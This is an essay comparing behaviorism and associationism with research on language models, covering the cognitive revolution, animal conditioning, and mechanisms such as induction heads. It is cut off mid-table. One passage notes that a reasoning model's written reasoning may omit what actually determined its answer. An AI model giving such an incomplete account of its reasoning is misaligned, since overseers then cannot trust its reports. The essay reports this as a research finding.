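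Other experiments test how models process several things at once. If a system handles a red square and a blue circle in parallel, it may mix up their features and report a red circle. The risk should increase as the objects share more features, not just as their number increases. Ku and colleagues report that models that take both images and text make such mistakes, and make them more often when there are more possible ways to mix up the features. The models easily find an object with a unique feature, but when only a combination of features sets the target apart, they do worse as clutter increases. People make similar errors when they have to answer after a brief glance. This is good evidence for parallel processing because it rests on a specific pattern of errors, not just on the models doing worse with more objects.

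Psychologists have also used reaction times to measure associations. People confirm that a canary can sing faster than they confirm that it can fly, supposedly because they link singing to canaries directly but flying to birds in general. With a language model, researchers can instead measure which word it chooses. When researchers asked GPT-4 to pair words such as "office", "salary" and "wedding" with either Julia or Ben, it often paired "wedding" with Julia and "office" with Ben. When they asked it directly whether women are poor at management, its answer warned against stereotypes. Ku and colleagues conclude that the word test uncovers associations that the model's safety training hides. They also report that these associations affect its later decisions. This matters because the pairings alone might only show that the model has learned the stereotype.

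For models that reason in writing before they answer, the closest substitute for reaction time is the length of that reasoning. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found in 2025 that such models tend to write more on the problems that take people longer. But researchers can't interpret this length as directly as Sternberg interpreted his slope, because developers can train a model to write more or less and because, as the experiments with hints showed, the text may leave out something that determined the answer.

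Researchers can also look for dissociations by comparing a model's performance with and without written reasoning. According to Ku and colleagues, models choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally when they reason in writing, and erratically when they don't. But on a few other tasks, such as learning to recognize strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, reasoning in words makes both models and people do worse.

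## Was behaviorism refuted by evidence, and was there a revolution at all?

Experiments refuted some general laws of learning that behaviorists relied on. But the best-known of these experiments came after psychologists had begun turning to cognitive explanations, and they didn't test behaviorists' arguments against inner causes. Whether the turn was a revolution depends largely on how strictly one uses the word.

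### A revolution with a birthday

In the usual story, Watson overthrew introspective psychology, and cognitive psychologists later overthrew behaviorism. George Miller dated the second revolution to 11 September 1956. That day fell during an MIT symposium where Newell and Simon presented their work on the Logic Theorist and Chomsky criticized existing theories of language.

Miller picked the date in a talk 23 years later. Chomsky may not have opposed behaviorism at the time. Radick, in *The Unmaking of a Modern Synthesis*, finds that Chomsky endorsed it in the mid-1950s and changed his mind between the summer of 1956 and the autumn of 1958. By then he saw behaviorism as support for the Cornell linguist Charles Hockett's rival approach to grammar.

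Leahey argues that neither revolution happened. His tests for a revolution come from three scholars. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes scientists working within a shared framework, or paradigm, until results it can't explain (anomalies) cause a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one. The historian I. Bernard Cohen held that people living through a revolution must recognize it as one, and another historian, Roy Porter, added that it must be fast and international.

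| Test | Leahey's answer for the cognitive revolution |
|---|---|
| Did one paradigm rule beforehand? | No, behaviorists disagreed about consciousness, physiology and intervening variables |
| Did anomalies cause a crisis? | No, there was only a vague unease, and most of the pressure came from outside psychology |
| Was there a short, sharp struggle? | No, the change took from 1948 to at least 1971 |
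| Was it international? | No, behaviorism was mostly American |
| Did a new paradigm take over? | No, cognitive psychologists agreed on little and still aimed to predict behavior |

Miller himself supplied evidence on the fourth point. In 1963 he attacked behaviorists in a talk at Oxford, which puzzled his audience. He later learned that England had only three behaviorists and that none of them had attended.

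Cohen considered the testimony of participants decisive in judging whether a revolution had occurred. Leahey thinks psychologists began to talk of a cognitive revolution only after reading Kuhn. One of them recalled that everybody at Minnesota carried Kuhn's book around. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, wrote of "the Behavioristic Revolution" a year before that book appeared, but they meant the rise of behaviorism, so Leahey's point about the later change stands. It is weaker evidence against a cognitive revolution than he wants, though, because a science can change deeply while nobody calls it a revolution. By his own account, American psychologists went from studying consciousness to studying behavior before 1913 almost without noticing.

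The tests about paradigms have a similar weakness. Leahey admits that by Kuhn's standards psychology has never had a period of normal science, and a field without one can't have a Kuhnian revolution, however much it changes. His claim about anomalies matters more here, because if he is right, evidence did not force psychologists to give up behaviorism.

### Hidden steps before the computer

One reason for Leahey's view is that by the 1950s many behaviorists already placed hidden steps between stimulus and response. According to mediational theory, a stimulus can produce a covert response, such as silently saying a word. That response then acts as a stimulus for the next response, and so on until the person does something others can see.

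Howard and Tracy Kendler used the theory to explain a difference between people and rats. Suppose an experimenter has four cups: large black, large white, small black and small white. She rewards choices of the large cups, then changes the rule. If she now rewards the small cups, the right response changes for all four. If she instead rewards the black cups, it changes for only two, the large white and the small black. A learner who had attached a separate response to each cup should find the first change harder, and rats do. Older children and adults find it easier. The Kendlers proposed that these people had learned a covert response to size, which they could keep while reversing only the final choice, and that switching to color required a new covert response.

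In 1971 the psychologist David Palermo listed a difference between children and animals as an anomaly for behaviorism. Leahey replies that such differences had already helped to produce mediational theory, which was thriving in the early 1960s. Many early cognitive psychologists had been mediational theorists, and Leahey thinks the computer mainly gave them a better language for processes they already believed in.

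That seems half right. Mediational theorists had accepted inner steps, but they assumed these were responses that followed the ordinary laws of conditioning. Sternberg's memory searches were too fast for a chain of silent words to explain. A program can also store a goal and return to it later, which is hard to describe as a response to the previous step.

Mediational theory still has defenders. Schlinger and Blakely (2024) restate it for behavior analysts in *A mediational theory of equivalence relations and transformation of function*. In one example from the ABAI post on reasoning machines, which they wrote with a colleague, a teacher asks a child to point to the cat. The child echoes "cat" while pointing, and the reward strengthens both responses. She can then name the picture without separate teaching.

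The post treats language models that reason in writing as strong support for the theory. Suppose a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When asked how many blue golf balls he has, such a model writes down 8 before it answers 4. Developers arrived at this method without consulting behavior analysts. But Newell and Simon would also have expected intermediate steps to help, since their program proved theorems by working through smaller goals. So the result isn't evidence for covert responses over cognitive processes.

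ABAI also considers it most effective to reward each correct step, because rewarding only the final answer can strengthen faulty logic. That can happen, but DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly with rewards for final answers, and R1 learned to write long, useful chains of reasoning.

### Pigs that stopped saving money

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They wrote that in many cases the conditioning had worked at first and then broken down.

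They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, giving them food after every four or five coins. The pigs learned quickly and worked eagerly. After some weeks or months, they began to drop the coins, push them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon that had learned to put one coin in a box would not let go when it had two, and spent minutes rubbing them together. About a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck a toy capsule off a slide dragged it into the cage and pounded it on the floor.

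All of these animals delayed or lost their reward by making movements that their species use to get food. Pigs root, and raccoons rub and wash their prey. Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift" and described it as a "clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They blamed three assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that any response can be conditioned to any stimulus about equally well.

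The Brelands' report consists of selected cases, without control groups or much measurement, but the same problem in pig after pig is hard to dismiss. According to an interview excerpt in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, behavior analysts, including Skinner at first, thought the Brelands were abandoning the field. Skinner later described such cases as competition between inherited and learned behavior. That is a reasonable answer, but it means a history of reinforcement isn't enough to predict what an animal will do. The Brelands kept using conditioning, which still worked on most of their animals.

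### Bright, noisy, sweet water

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested the third assumption directly in 1966. Ten years earlier, Gregory Kimble had written that almost any response an animal can make can be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive (quoted by Macmillan in a textbook).

Garcia and Koelling let thirsty rats drink sweetened water from a spout. Each lick also set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

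| | Rats that had been ill | Rats that had been shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Strong aversion | Weak aversion |
| Light and noise | Weak aversion | Strong aversion |

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that this is a double dissociation, the same pattern psychologists look for in patients with brain damage. The reversal would not occur if one cue were simply easier to learn about or one punishment were stronger, so what a rat learned depended on the combination of cue and consequence.

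Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. One reviewer objected that nobody knew how X-ray reinforcement worked, and Garcia remarked that this reviewer apparently believed everyone knew how shock reinforcement worked.

Critics later raised a better objection. The experiment had no control groups, so illness might have made rats wary of any unfamiliar taste, and shock might have made them wary of any unfamiliar light or noise, even if they had not learned to link the events. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist but are short-lived. The effect of shock was gone after five minutes, and that of illness after six hours. They then exposed rats once to a taste or a light, followed by either illness or shock, and gave them the other punishment the next day, so every rat had been both ill and shocked when it was tested four days later. The rats almost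 completely avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before shock, but showed no sign of having learned to avoid a taste that had come before shock or a light that had come before illness.

Another possibility was that adult rats had learned from experience that food can make them ill. But Domjan and a colleague found the same pattern in one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes had not opened, so they used the feel of a cardboard floor instead of the light.

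These results refute Kimble's law and are evidence against a broad reading of Leahey's claim that behaviorism had no serious anomalies. But they came five and ten years after the date Miller gave for the birth of cognitive science, so they can't have started the change. They also didn't show that psychologists need to explain behavior by thoughts or programs. Garcia measured drinking, and his rats learned by conditioning. Many researchers responded by turning to biology.

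*A Boojum Worth Taming* (Samipour, 2026) summarizes an argument from *Taming the boojum* (Bowers, 2022) that calling each failure a "biological constraint" only produced a list of exceptions. A later approach starts from how an animal's behavior is already organized. A hunting rat, for example, first goes where prey is likely, then tracks it, then seizes it, and conditioning changes how these stages are connected. This could also explain the pigs, if they came to treat the coin as food because it regularly came before food.

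### When behaviorism declined

Two citation studies make it possible to date the change without relying on anyone's memories. Both group psychologists who tend to be cited together, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance who counts as a behaviorist. *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020) found that in the 1920s the behaviorist group received only 19 percent of the citations to the 201 most-cited authors, while psychologists who worked on mental and educational testing received 33 percent.

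*A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues) covers 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990. The table gives each group's share of citations to the roughly 800 most-cited authors.

| Period | Behaviorists | Cognitive psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | 14% | no separate group |
| 1956–1960 | 26% | no separate group |
| 1961–1965 | 22% | 18% |
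| 1971–1975 | about 21% | 26% |
| 1986–1990 | 5% | 28% |

So behaviorism was close to its peak when Chomsky's review and the Brelands' article appeared, and it held its share for about another decade. At first, cognitive psychologists took share mainly from psychoanalysts and mental testers. This fits Leahey's account of gradual change much better than it fits a sudden overthrow.

The citation figures are weaker evidence against the idea that behaviorists ever dominated, because they cover all of psychology, including fields that never competed with research on rats. Even so, in the late 1940s a group of other experimental psychologists, including Gestalt psychologists, received 12 percent of citations, almost as much as the behaviorists. Citations also measure attention, and a theory can lose attention without anyone showing it to be false.

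### What survived

Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, suggests that the cognitive approach may simply have been more exciting to graduate students, while behaviorists had turned to ever smaller problems. He also considers whether nothing happened to behaviorism at all. The main association for behavior analysis had more than 4,200 members in 2003, and behaviorist methods were widely used, for example to treat phobias and teach autistic children. Roediger, himself a cognitive psychologist, adds that the behaviorists won in one sense, because even researchers who study memory record what people do.

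Research on conditioning survived too, but its explanations changed. Rescorla wrote in 1988 that psychologists no longer saw conditioning as a process in which one stimulus takes over the response to another because the two occur together. They now thought that an animal learns how events are related and so comes to represent its surroundings. In 1972 he and Allan Wagner had proposed that animals learn in proportion to their surprise. In a simple form, the rule is:

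new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward − old prediction)

Suppose a light always comes before one unit of food and the learning rate is 0.5. The animal's prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875. Each step is smaller because the food is less surprising. If the experimenter adds a tone once the animal fully predicts the food from the light, the animal learns almost nothing about the tone, even though the tone and food occur together every time.

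Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two founders of modern reinforcement learning, built on this idea. Their algorithm updates its prediction from moment to moment, so the surprise gradually moves from the reward to the earliest signal that predicts it. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal instead, and if no juice came, their firing dropped when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that the algorithm's prediction error behaves the same way.

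The behaviorists' interest in how rewards change behavior led to one of the best-supported connections between a learning algorithm and the brain. This doesn't vindicate Skinner's view that psychologists can leave out the middle link, because a prediction is an internal state, and the neurons respond differently to the same juice depending on what the monkey expects.

### What a disputed history can teach

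If new theories, computers and students' enthusiasm did much to cause behaviorism's decline, that decline is poor evidence that its methods were bad. Someone who objects that a test of a language model is "behaviorist" still has to say which behaviorist claim the test depends on and what is wrong with that claim. The assumption that the same reward will teach any model any habit equally well resembles Kimble's, and the Brelands' experience with pigs is a good reason for developers to check it. A researcher who gives each of two models the same two kinds of prompt and compares all four results is using Garcia and Koelling's design, and may need better controls, as they did.

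## Do language models bring back the associationism that cognitive science rejected?

Language models bring back part of associationism, the view that minds learn by strengthening links between ideas or events that occur together. Developers train the models with an extended form of a learning rule that psychologists use to explain conditioning, and models trained this way have achieved far more than critics of associationism expected. But the models learn more than links. Researchers have found mechanisms in trained models that perform the same operation on whatever words they receive, much as a rule does.

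The dispute was already well under way in 1992, when Leahey mentioned connectionism as a possible source of psychology's next revolution. Connectionists explain thinking with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, and a language model is a very large network of this kind.

### Three claims in one

British philosophers first used association to explain why thoughts follow one another in reliable patterns, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*. David Hume held that one idea leads to another when the things they represent resemble each other, occur close together, or are cause and effect. Psychologists later applied association to behavior instead of ideas. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that regularly preceded food, and Edward Thorndike's cats learned to work a lever to escape from a box. Clark Hull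 wrote equations for the strength of such associations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* separates several claims that these thinkers tended to hold together. Three of them matter here:

1. Learning consists of forming and adjusting links in response to experience.
2. What the mind stores is nothing but links.
3. Thinking is nothing but passing from one idea to the next along them.

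Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A child whose father always makes dinner when he gets home may form a link, so that his arrival makes her think of dinner. Or she may learn that *if* he is home, dinner will come soon. This is a proposition, so it can be true or false, unlike a link, which only makes one idea bring up another. For example, a person can link "green" with "toucan" without believing that any toucan is green.

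Reasons also don't change links. Someone who was sick after eating fish may feel ill at the smell of it, even after finding out that the fish had been poisoned. By contrast, anyone can infer from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" that the match is off, and the same step works whatever the sentences are about.

The encyclopedia adds a fourth claim, about the machinery. A network of links can run a program that manipulates symbols, so knowing that a language model consists of weighted connections doesn't tell us what it stores or how it thinks.

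### Two cues share one prediction

Experiments in the 1960s challenged the simplest version of the first claim, that events become linked whenever they occur together. Rescorla's *Pavlovian Conditioning* describes rats that received shocks while a tone was on. If shocks were just as likely when the tone was off, the rats learned almost nothing about the tone, even though they had received as many shocks during it as other rats that came to fear it. Leon Kamin found a related effect called blocking: once an animal has learned that a light predicts an outcome, it learns little about a tone added to the light.

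In its full form, Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 rule explains blocking by having all the cues share one prediction:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

Suppose the shock counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.25, and earlier training has brought the light's strength to 0.9. On the first trial with both cues, their total strength is 0.9, so the error is 0.1 and each cue gains 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. For rats with no earlier training, the total is 0, so the error is 1 and each cue gains 0.25.

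| Trials with light and tone together | Strength of tone, light already trained | Strength of tone, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.438 |
| Many | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Both groups experience the tone and the shock together equally often, but the tone becomes ten times as strong for the second group.

Twelve years earlier, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published a rule for training a simple network, whose output is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight:

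change in a weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

If each input is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe an experiment in which Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower used it to explain a human error. People learned to diagnose imaginary patients with a common disease or a rare one. One symptom was an equally good sign of both, yet people who saw it chose the rare disease more often, and so did a network trained with the rule. But Dawson (2008) points out that a simple network called a perceptron can be formally equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model and still predict different results.

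Language models learn from the same kind of error, the difference between a target and a prediction. When pretraining raised the probability of "mat" in proportion to 1 − 0.2, the target was 1 and the model's prediction was 0.2. In a model's last layer, the basic change to a weight has exactly the form of Widrow and Hoff's rule, with an activation as the input.

Philosophers disagree about whether learning by error correction still counts as association. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Jerry Fodor think that adding error correction gives up the simplicity that made associationism attractive, while defenders see it as a refinement. The defenders seem right about the first claim, since the learner still adjusts connections a little at a time and never forms a hypothesis.

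### What more layers add

Suppose food follows a light alone and a tone alone, but never the two together. A network with one layer of weights can't learn this. It needs a weight of 1 for each cue, so it predicts 2 instead of 0 when both appear. In 1969, the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out many such limits, including that perceptrons can't learn to tell connected figures from unconnected ones. LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* says that interest and funding then fell dramatically.

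An extra unit between input and output solves the food problem. If it is active only when both cues are present and has a weight of −2 to the output, the prediction for both together is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Training that unit is difficult because the data include the correct output but not the correct activity for the unit in between.

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Suppose the output is too high, and raising a hidden unit's activity by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.2. The training program then changes the weights leading into that unit to make it more active. It repeats the calculation layer by layer back to the input. The network can therefore learn which features to use, whereas Widrow and Hoff's network could only learn how much weight to give features that somebody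 had chosen.

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that this supports a fairly strong form of the first claim. Associationists held that one gradual, error-driven process could teach an animal very different things, and the same training method now works for language, images and board games. Developers put much of their ingenuity into turning each problem into a series of predictions that a program could correct. To train an image generator, for example, they add random noise to pictures and have the network predict the noise.

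### Learning the past tense without a rule

Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they first memorize the word, then discover the rule "add *-ed*" and apply it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland showed that a network with no such rule could make the same mistakes.

Their network had one layer of adjustable weights connecting the sounds of a verb's stem to the sounds of its past tense. They trained it on 10 common verbs, 8 of them irregular, and then added 410 others that were mostly regular. The network quickly began adding *-ed* to irregular verbs it had gotten right before, then slowly relearned them. By the end of training, it was nearly perfect on all 420 verbs. On regular verbs that were not in its training set, it got about 92 percent of the sound features right.

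Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long reply in 1988. They pointed out that the mistakes had come from the training schedule, in which the share of regular verbs suddenly jumped from 20 to 80 percent. Children's vocabularies show no such jump. The network did worse on whole words than on features. It got the past tense of about a third of the new regular verbs wrong, and its errors included "squakt" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail". It also had access only to sound, so it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Pinker later argued that people store irregular verbs in an associative memory and use a rule for the rest.

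Experiments with made-up verbs gave his view some support. People accept "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles real irregular verbs, but they don't accept "nust" for "nist". They add *-ed* just as readily to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", whereas the network's use of *-ed* depended heavily on resemblance. In response, McClelland and Patterson reported that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that both a verb's sound and its meaning affect its use. A rule that applies to every verb alike should appear suddenly, and its use should not depend on sound or meaning.

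Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and found it unclear which side had won. Newer networks avoid the worst failures of the early ones. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained one that handled new regular verbs almost perfectly, though others found that its answers for made-up verbs matched people's less closely than they had first seemed to. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had GPT-J, an older language model, turn made-up adjectives into nouns. For words like "friquish", where English reliably uses *-ness*, a rule and a comparison with similar known words predicted the model's choices equally well. For words like "cormasive", where both *-ity* and *-ness* are possible, the comparison predicted them much better. So at least one language model seems to form new words largely by their resemblance to known ones, as Rumelhart and McClelland would have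 expected.

### John loves Mary

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument against connectionism in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property of thought they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that can fill different roles, as words do in a sentence. Thoughts have this structure according to the language of thought hypothesis, the rival view to associationism. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes it as the view that mental representations share core features with formal languages.

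Links alone can't represent who does what to whom. If thinking that John loves Mary just means activating "John", "loves" and "Mary", it is the same as thinking that Mary loves John. A designer could add separate units for "John as lover" and "John as loved", but a network might then have one of these units and lack the other.

Conditioning researchers had by then moved beyond simple links. Rescorla showed pigeons a signal followed by a disc that was red on one half and striped on the other. He then changed what the whole disc and its halves predicted about food, and the birds' response to the signal depended on what the whole disc predicted rather than the halves. They had formed a representation of the combination and linked the signal to it. But a representation that only combines John, loving and Mary doesn't specify who loves whom.

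Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma. If their networks had no representations with parts and roles, the networks couldn't explain systematicity. If the networks did have such representations, they were only a way of building a symbol-processing machine, and the interesting psychology was in the symbols. Some philosophers responded by denying that human thought is very systematic. Most connectionists set out to build networks that could recombine what they had learned.

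### New combinations of old words

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this ability by training networks to translate simple commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into two walking actions. The training data included thousands of commands, but "jump" appeared only on its own. Any child who understands "walk twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". The networks got only about 1 percent of the new commands that combined "jump" with other words right.

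Five years later they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, in which the word meanings kept changing. It could do well only by working out each new language from a few examples. On a test with nonsense words, it gave the correct answer about as often as people did, roughly 80 percent of the time. But it failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result from 2025, in which networks trained to learn words could learn a new one from a single example.

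Language models can reach the same result without special training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got an OpenAI model to solve at least 99 percent of Lake and Baroni's commands, including the long ones. They supplied the strategy themselves, in 14 worked examples that showed the model how to break a command into parts. The commands had been on the web for years, but the model probably didn't recall the answers from memory, because it solved only 16 percent when it reasoned in writing without being shown how to split the commands up.

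Florian Redhardt and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations as the networks and their training sets grow, provided the training covers enough of the possible tasks. When a network succeeded, a simple probe could identify the separate parts of the task from its activations. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, judges that deep networks have gone a long way toward overcoming the limits of older networks. That seems right, and it refutes the claim that networks can't generalize systematically, though it doesn't explain how they do it.

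### How a model copies a pair of words

The best-understood mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network whose attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Suppose the text is "Velda Korm sold the boat. Later that year, Velda", and that each word and punctuation mark is one token. The model can predict "Korm" in three steps:

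1. In an early layer, one head copies information from each word to the word after it. The activations at "Korm" now also carry the information "preceded by Velda".
2. At the second "Velda", a head in a later layer compares the current word with that added information at every position. Only "Korm" matches. If its score is 4 and the other ten positions score 0, "Korm" receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10), or about 85 percent, of the head's attention.
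3. The head copies the identity of the word at that position, which raises the probability that the model will continue with "Korm".

The head in the third step is the induction head, and it depends on the one in the first. Models with only one layer of attention can't combine the two steps. In slightly larger models, Olsson's group found that induction heads appeared quite abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models damaged this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

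Hume would have recognized the result as association, since one word brings up another that once followed it. But no weight links "Velda" to "Korm". The weights stay the same while the model reads, and the mechanism works equally well on random words that have never occurred together before. It is in effect a general procedure for finding the last place where the current word occurred and predicting whatever came next. Training gradually adjusted the model's connections, and this produced a mechanism that can form a new association in a single step by following a rule.

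### Keeping track of who is who

To represent John loving Mary, a model also has to bind each name to a role. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied a similar problem in 2023. They found that when a prompt says Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok, models add one pattern, a kind of tag, to the activations for both "Alice" and "Paris", and a different one to those for "Bob" and "Bangkok". When they swapped the tags on the names, the models answered that Alice lived in Bangkok. The family-tree experiments, in which Eve took over Beth's position, also suggest that a name can keep its own pattern while its role changes, as systematicity requires.

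In 2025 Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière studied how a small transformer learns to bind variables. It read short programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b", mixed with distracting chains of assignments, and had to give the value of c. At first it named numbers at random. Then it used a shortcut that favored assignments near the start of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chain, although nobody had built in a rule for looking up variables. Interventions showed that attention heads passed the value from one variable to the next.

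Also in 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for rules in the large model Llama 3 70B. They gave it triplets in which the third word repeated the first, and had it complete a new triplet. Some attention heads represented each word by its place in the pattern, as A or B. Others predicted that the next item should be an A, and a third group retrieved the word that A stood for.

None of this works as cleanly as a computer program. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found in 2025 that models can locate a name by its position in a short list, but that this becomes unreliable in the middle of a longer one. The models then also rely on the words themselves, such as "pie" to find the person who loves pie. Older language models, like people, were also more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was true.

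### Three views of what a model is

Roitblat treats language models as stimulus-response machines, with each layer as another set of internal links. He thinks a model has to learn each link between a context and the next word separately, and that it stores only a word's probability. That would make all three claims true of it. He is right that passing a test doesn't prove intelligence. But an induction head can complete a pair that never appeared in training, and a word's probability is only the final output of a computation that also represents roles and relationships.

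Roitblat also says that such models can't represent situations contrary to fact. In reply, a reader asked Google's Gemini Flash whether "Blood Moon" would still be a good name for the Moon during an eclipse if human blood were blue and the atmosphere scattered red light most strongly instead of blue. The model correctly answered yes, since the light reaching the Moon through our atmosphere would then be blue. One answer proves little, and the reader admitted that somebody might have written it down before, but the answer is hard to explain by a stored link between words.

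Cameron Buckner sees the success of deep learning as support for a richer kind of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. In a 2023 book he argues that a learner can start without innate ideas if it has general faculties such as memory, attention and imagination. His view accepts the first claim with additions and rejects the other two. Rothschild agrees that the same learning mechanism works in many domains, but thinks it is still an open question how much specific structure human learners start with. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) hold that the relevance of language models to human thought depends on suitable limits on their design and training.

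The third view is that a network learns, through gradual training, to carry out operations that resemble symbol manipulation. Rothschild defends much of this view, arguing that associationist training produces systems whose processing isn't associationist.

| | Learning adjusts links | Only links are stored | Thought only follows links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roitblat, on language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
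| Buckner | Yes, with general faculties | No | No |
| Symbol-like operations, learned gradually | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence from language models | Mostly yes | Partly, for facts in the weights | No, though associations influence it |

The evidence on the second claim is mixed because of the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", so the fact stored in its weights behaves like a one-way link, but the model can usually make the inference when "A is B" is in its prompt. People also show a one-way effect when they always hear "salt and pepper", since they think of pepper after salt more readily than salt after pepper.

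The third view fits this evidence best. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that it concedes their point, since a network that binds names to roles is only a way of building a symbol-processing machine. But such a machine would look up the fifth name on a list as reliably as the first, and its judgment of whether an argument is valid wouldn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable. A purely symbolic description of a language model would fail to predict the model's errors on these tasks, so the network that carries out the operations is part of the explanation.

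## Is model psychology repeating behaviorism?

Model psychology repeats behaviorism only in part. Many researchers judge a language model by its answers alone, much as behaviorists judged a rat by its bar presses. But they often conclude from those answers that the model reasons, understands or has a personality, conclusions Watson and Skinner would have objected to. The charge of behaviorism fits some uses of test scores much better than it fits carefully designed behavioral experiments.

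### The case against judging by output

Konigsberg, who made the fullest version of the charge in April 2026, traces the problem to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. Most writers treat this as a practical way to avoid arguing about definitions. Konigsberg thinks it also made convincing output enough evidence to settle whether a machine thinks, however the machine produced it.

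The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of what it thought and felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can be sure that other people think. Konigsberg replies that we can infer a machine's thoughts and feelings only from its behavior, while we have other evidence about people. When a woman says she is in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system like ours and that she learned what pain means by feeling it.

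He argues that AI researchers kept Turing's standard of evidence while making larger claims. Nobody said that the chess computer Deep Blue understood chess, but a language model can take tests in law, medicine and mathematics, so people are tempted to read a high average score as general intelligence. Developers also train models by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful. Judging the trained model by whether it seems thoughtful is therefore circular, because it mostly checks that the training worked.

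Konigsberg also states the problem formally. Let *o* be an output, such as a correct answer, and let M(*o*) be the set of mechanisms that could have produced it. These may include combining learned rules, recalling a nearly identical problem and exploiting a superficial cue in the question. A test shows *o* but not which mechanism produced it. Only some of these mechanisms deserve to be called reasoning, so he concludes that no test limited to inputs and outputs, however well designed, can show that a system reasons. Block used his lookup table to make a similar point about definitions of intelligence.

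### What an irrelevant sentence rules out

Konigsberg's main example is a 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues, who added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. A problem about the price of apples might also mention 15 books on a shelf. The correct answers stayed the same, but the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Those models are several generations old. Newer ones score almost perfectly on the original problems, but extra sentences may still distract them, since high scores on the original problems did not reveal the weakness in 2023.

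Konigsberg considers the drop consistent with memorization and inconsistent with genuine reasoning. Suppose a model's score fell from 95 to 75 percent. We can rule out a model that recalls answers by their exact wording, which should have failed nearly every altered problem, and a perfect reasoner, which should have lost nothing. But a model that usually reasons and sometimes misjudges which facts matter could easily score 75 percent. School problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a model might learn to assume that every number matters.

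Testing more changes could narrow down the mechanism. The table shows how four possible mechanisms would perform after three different changes to the problem "Mia buys 4 apples at $3 each. How much does she pay?"

| Mechanism | Different prices and quantities | Added: "The shelf was blue" | Added: "There were 15 books on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer to this exact text | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
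| Matches the wording to a familiar type of problem | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
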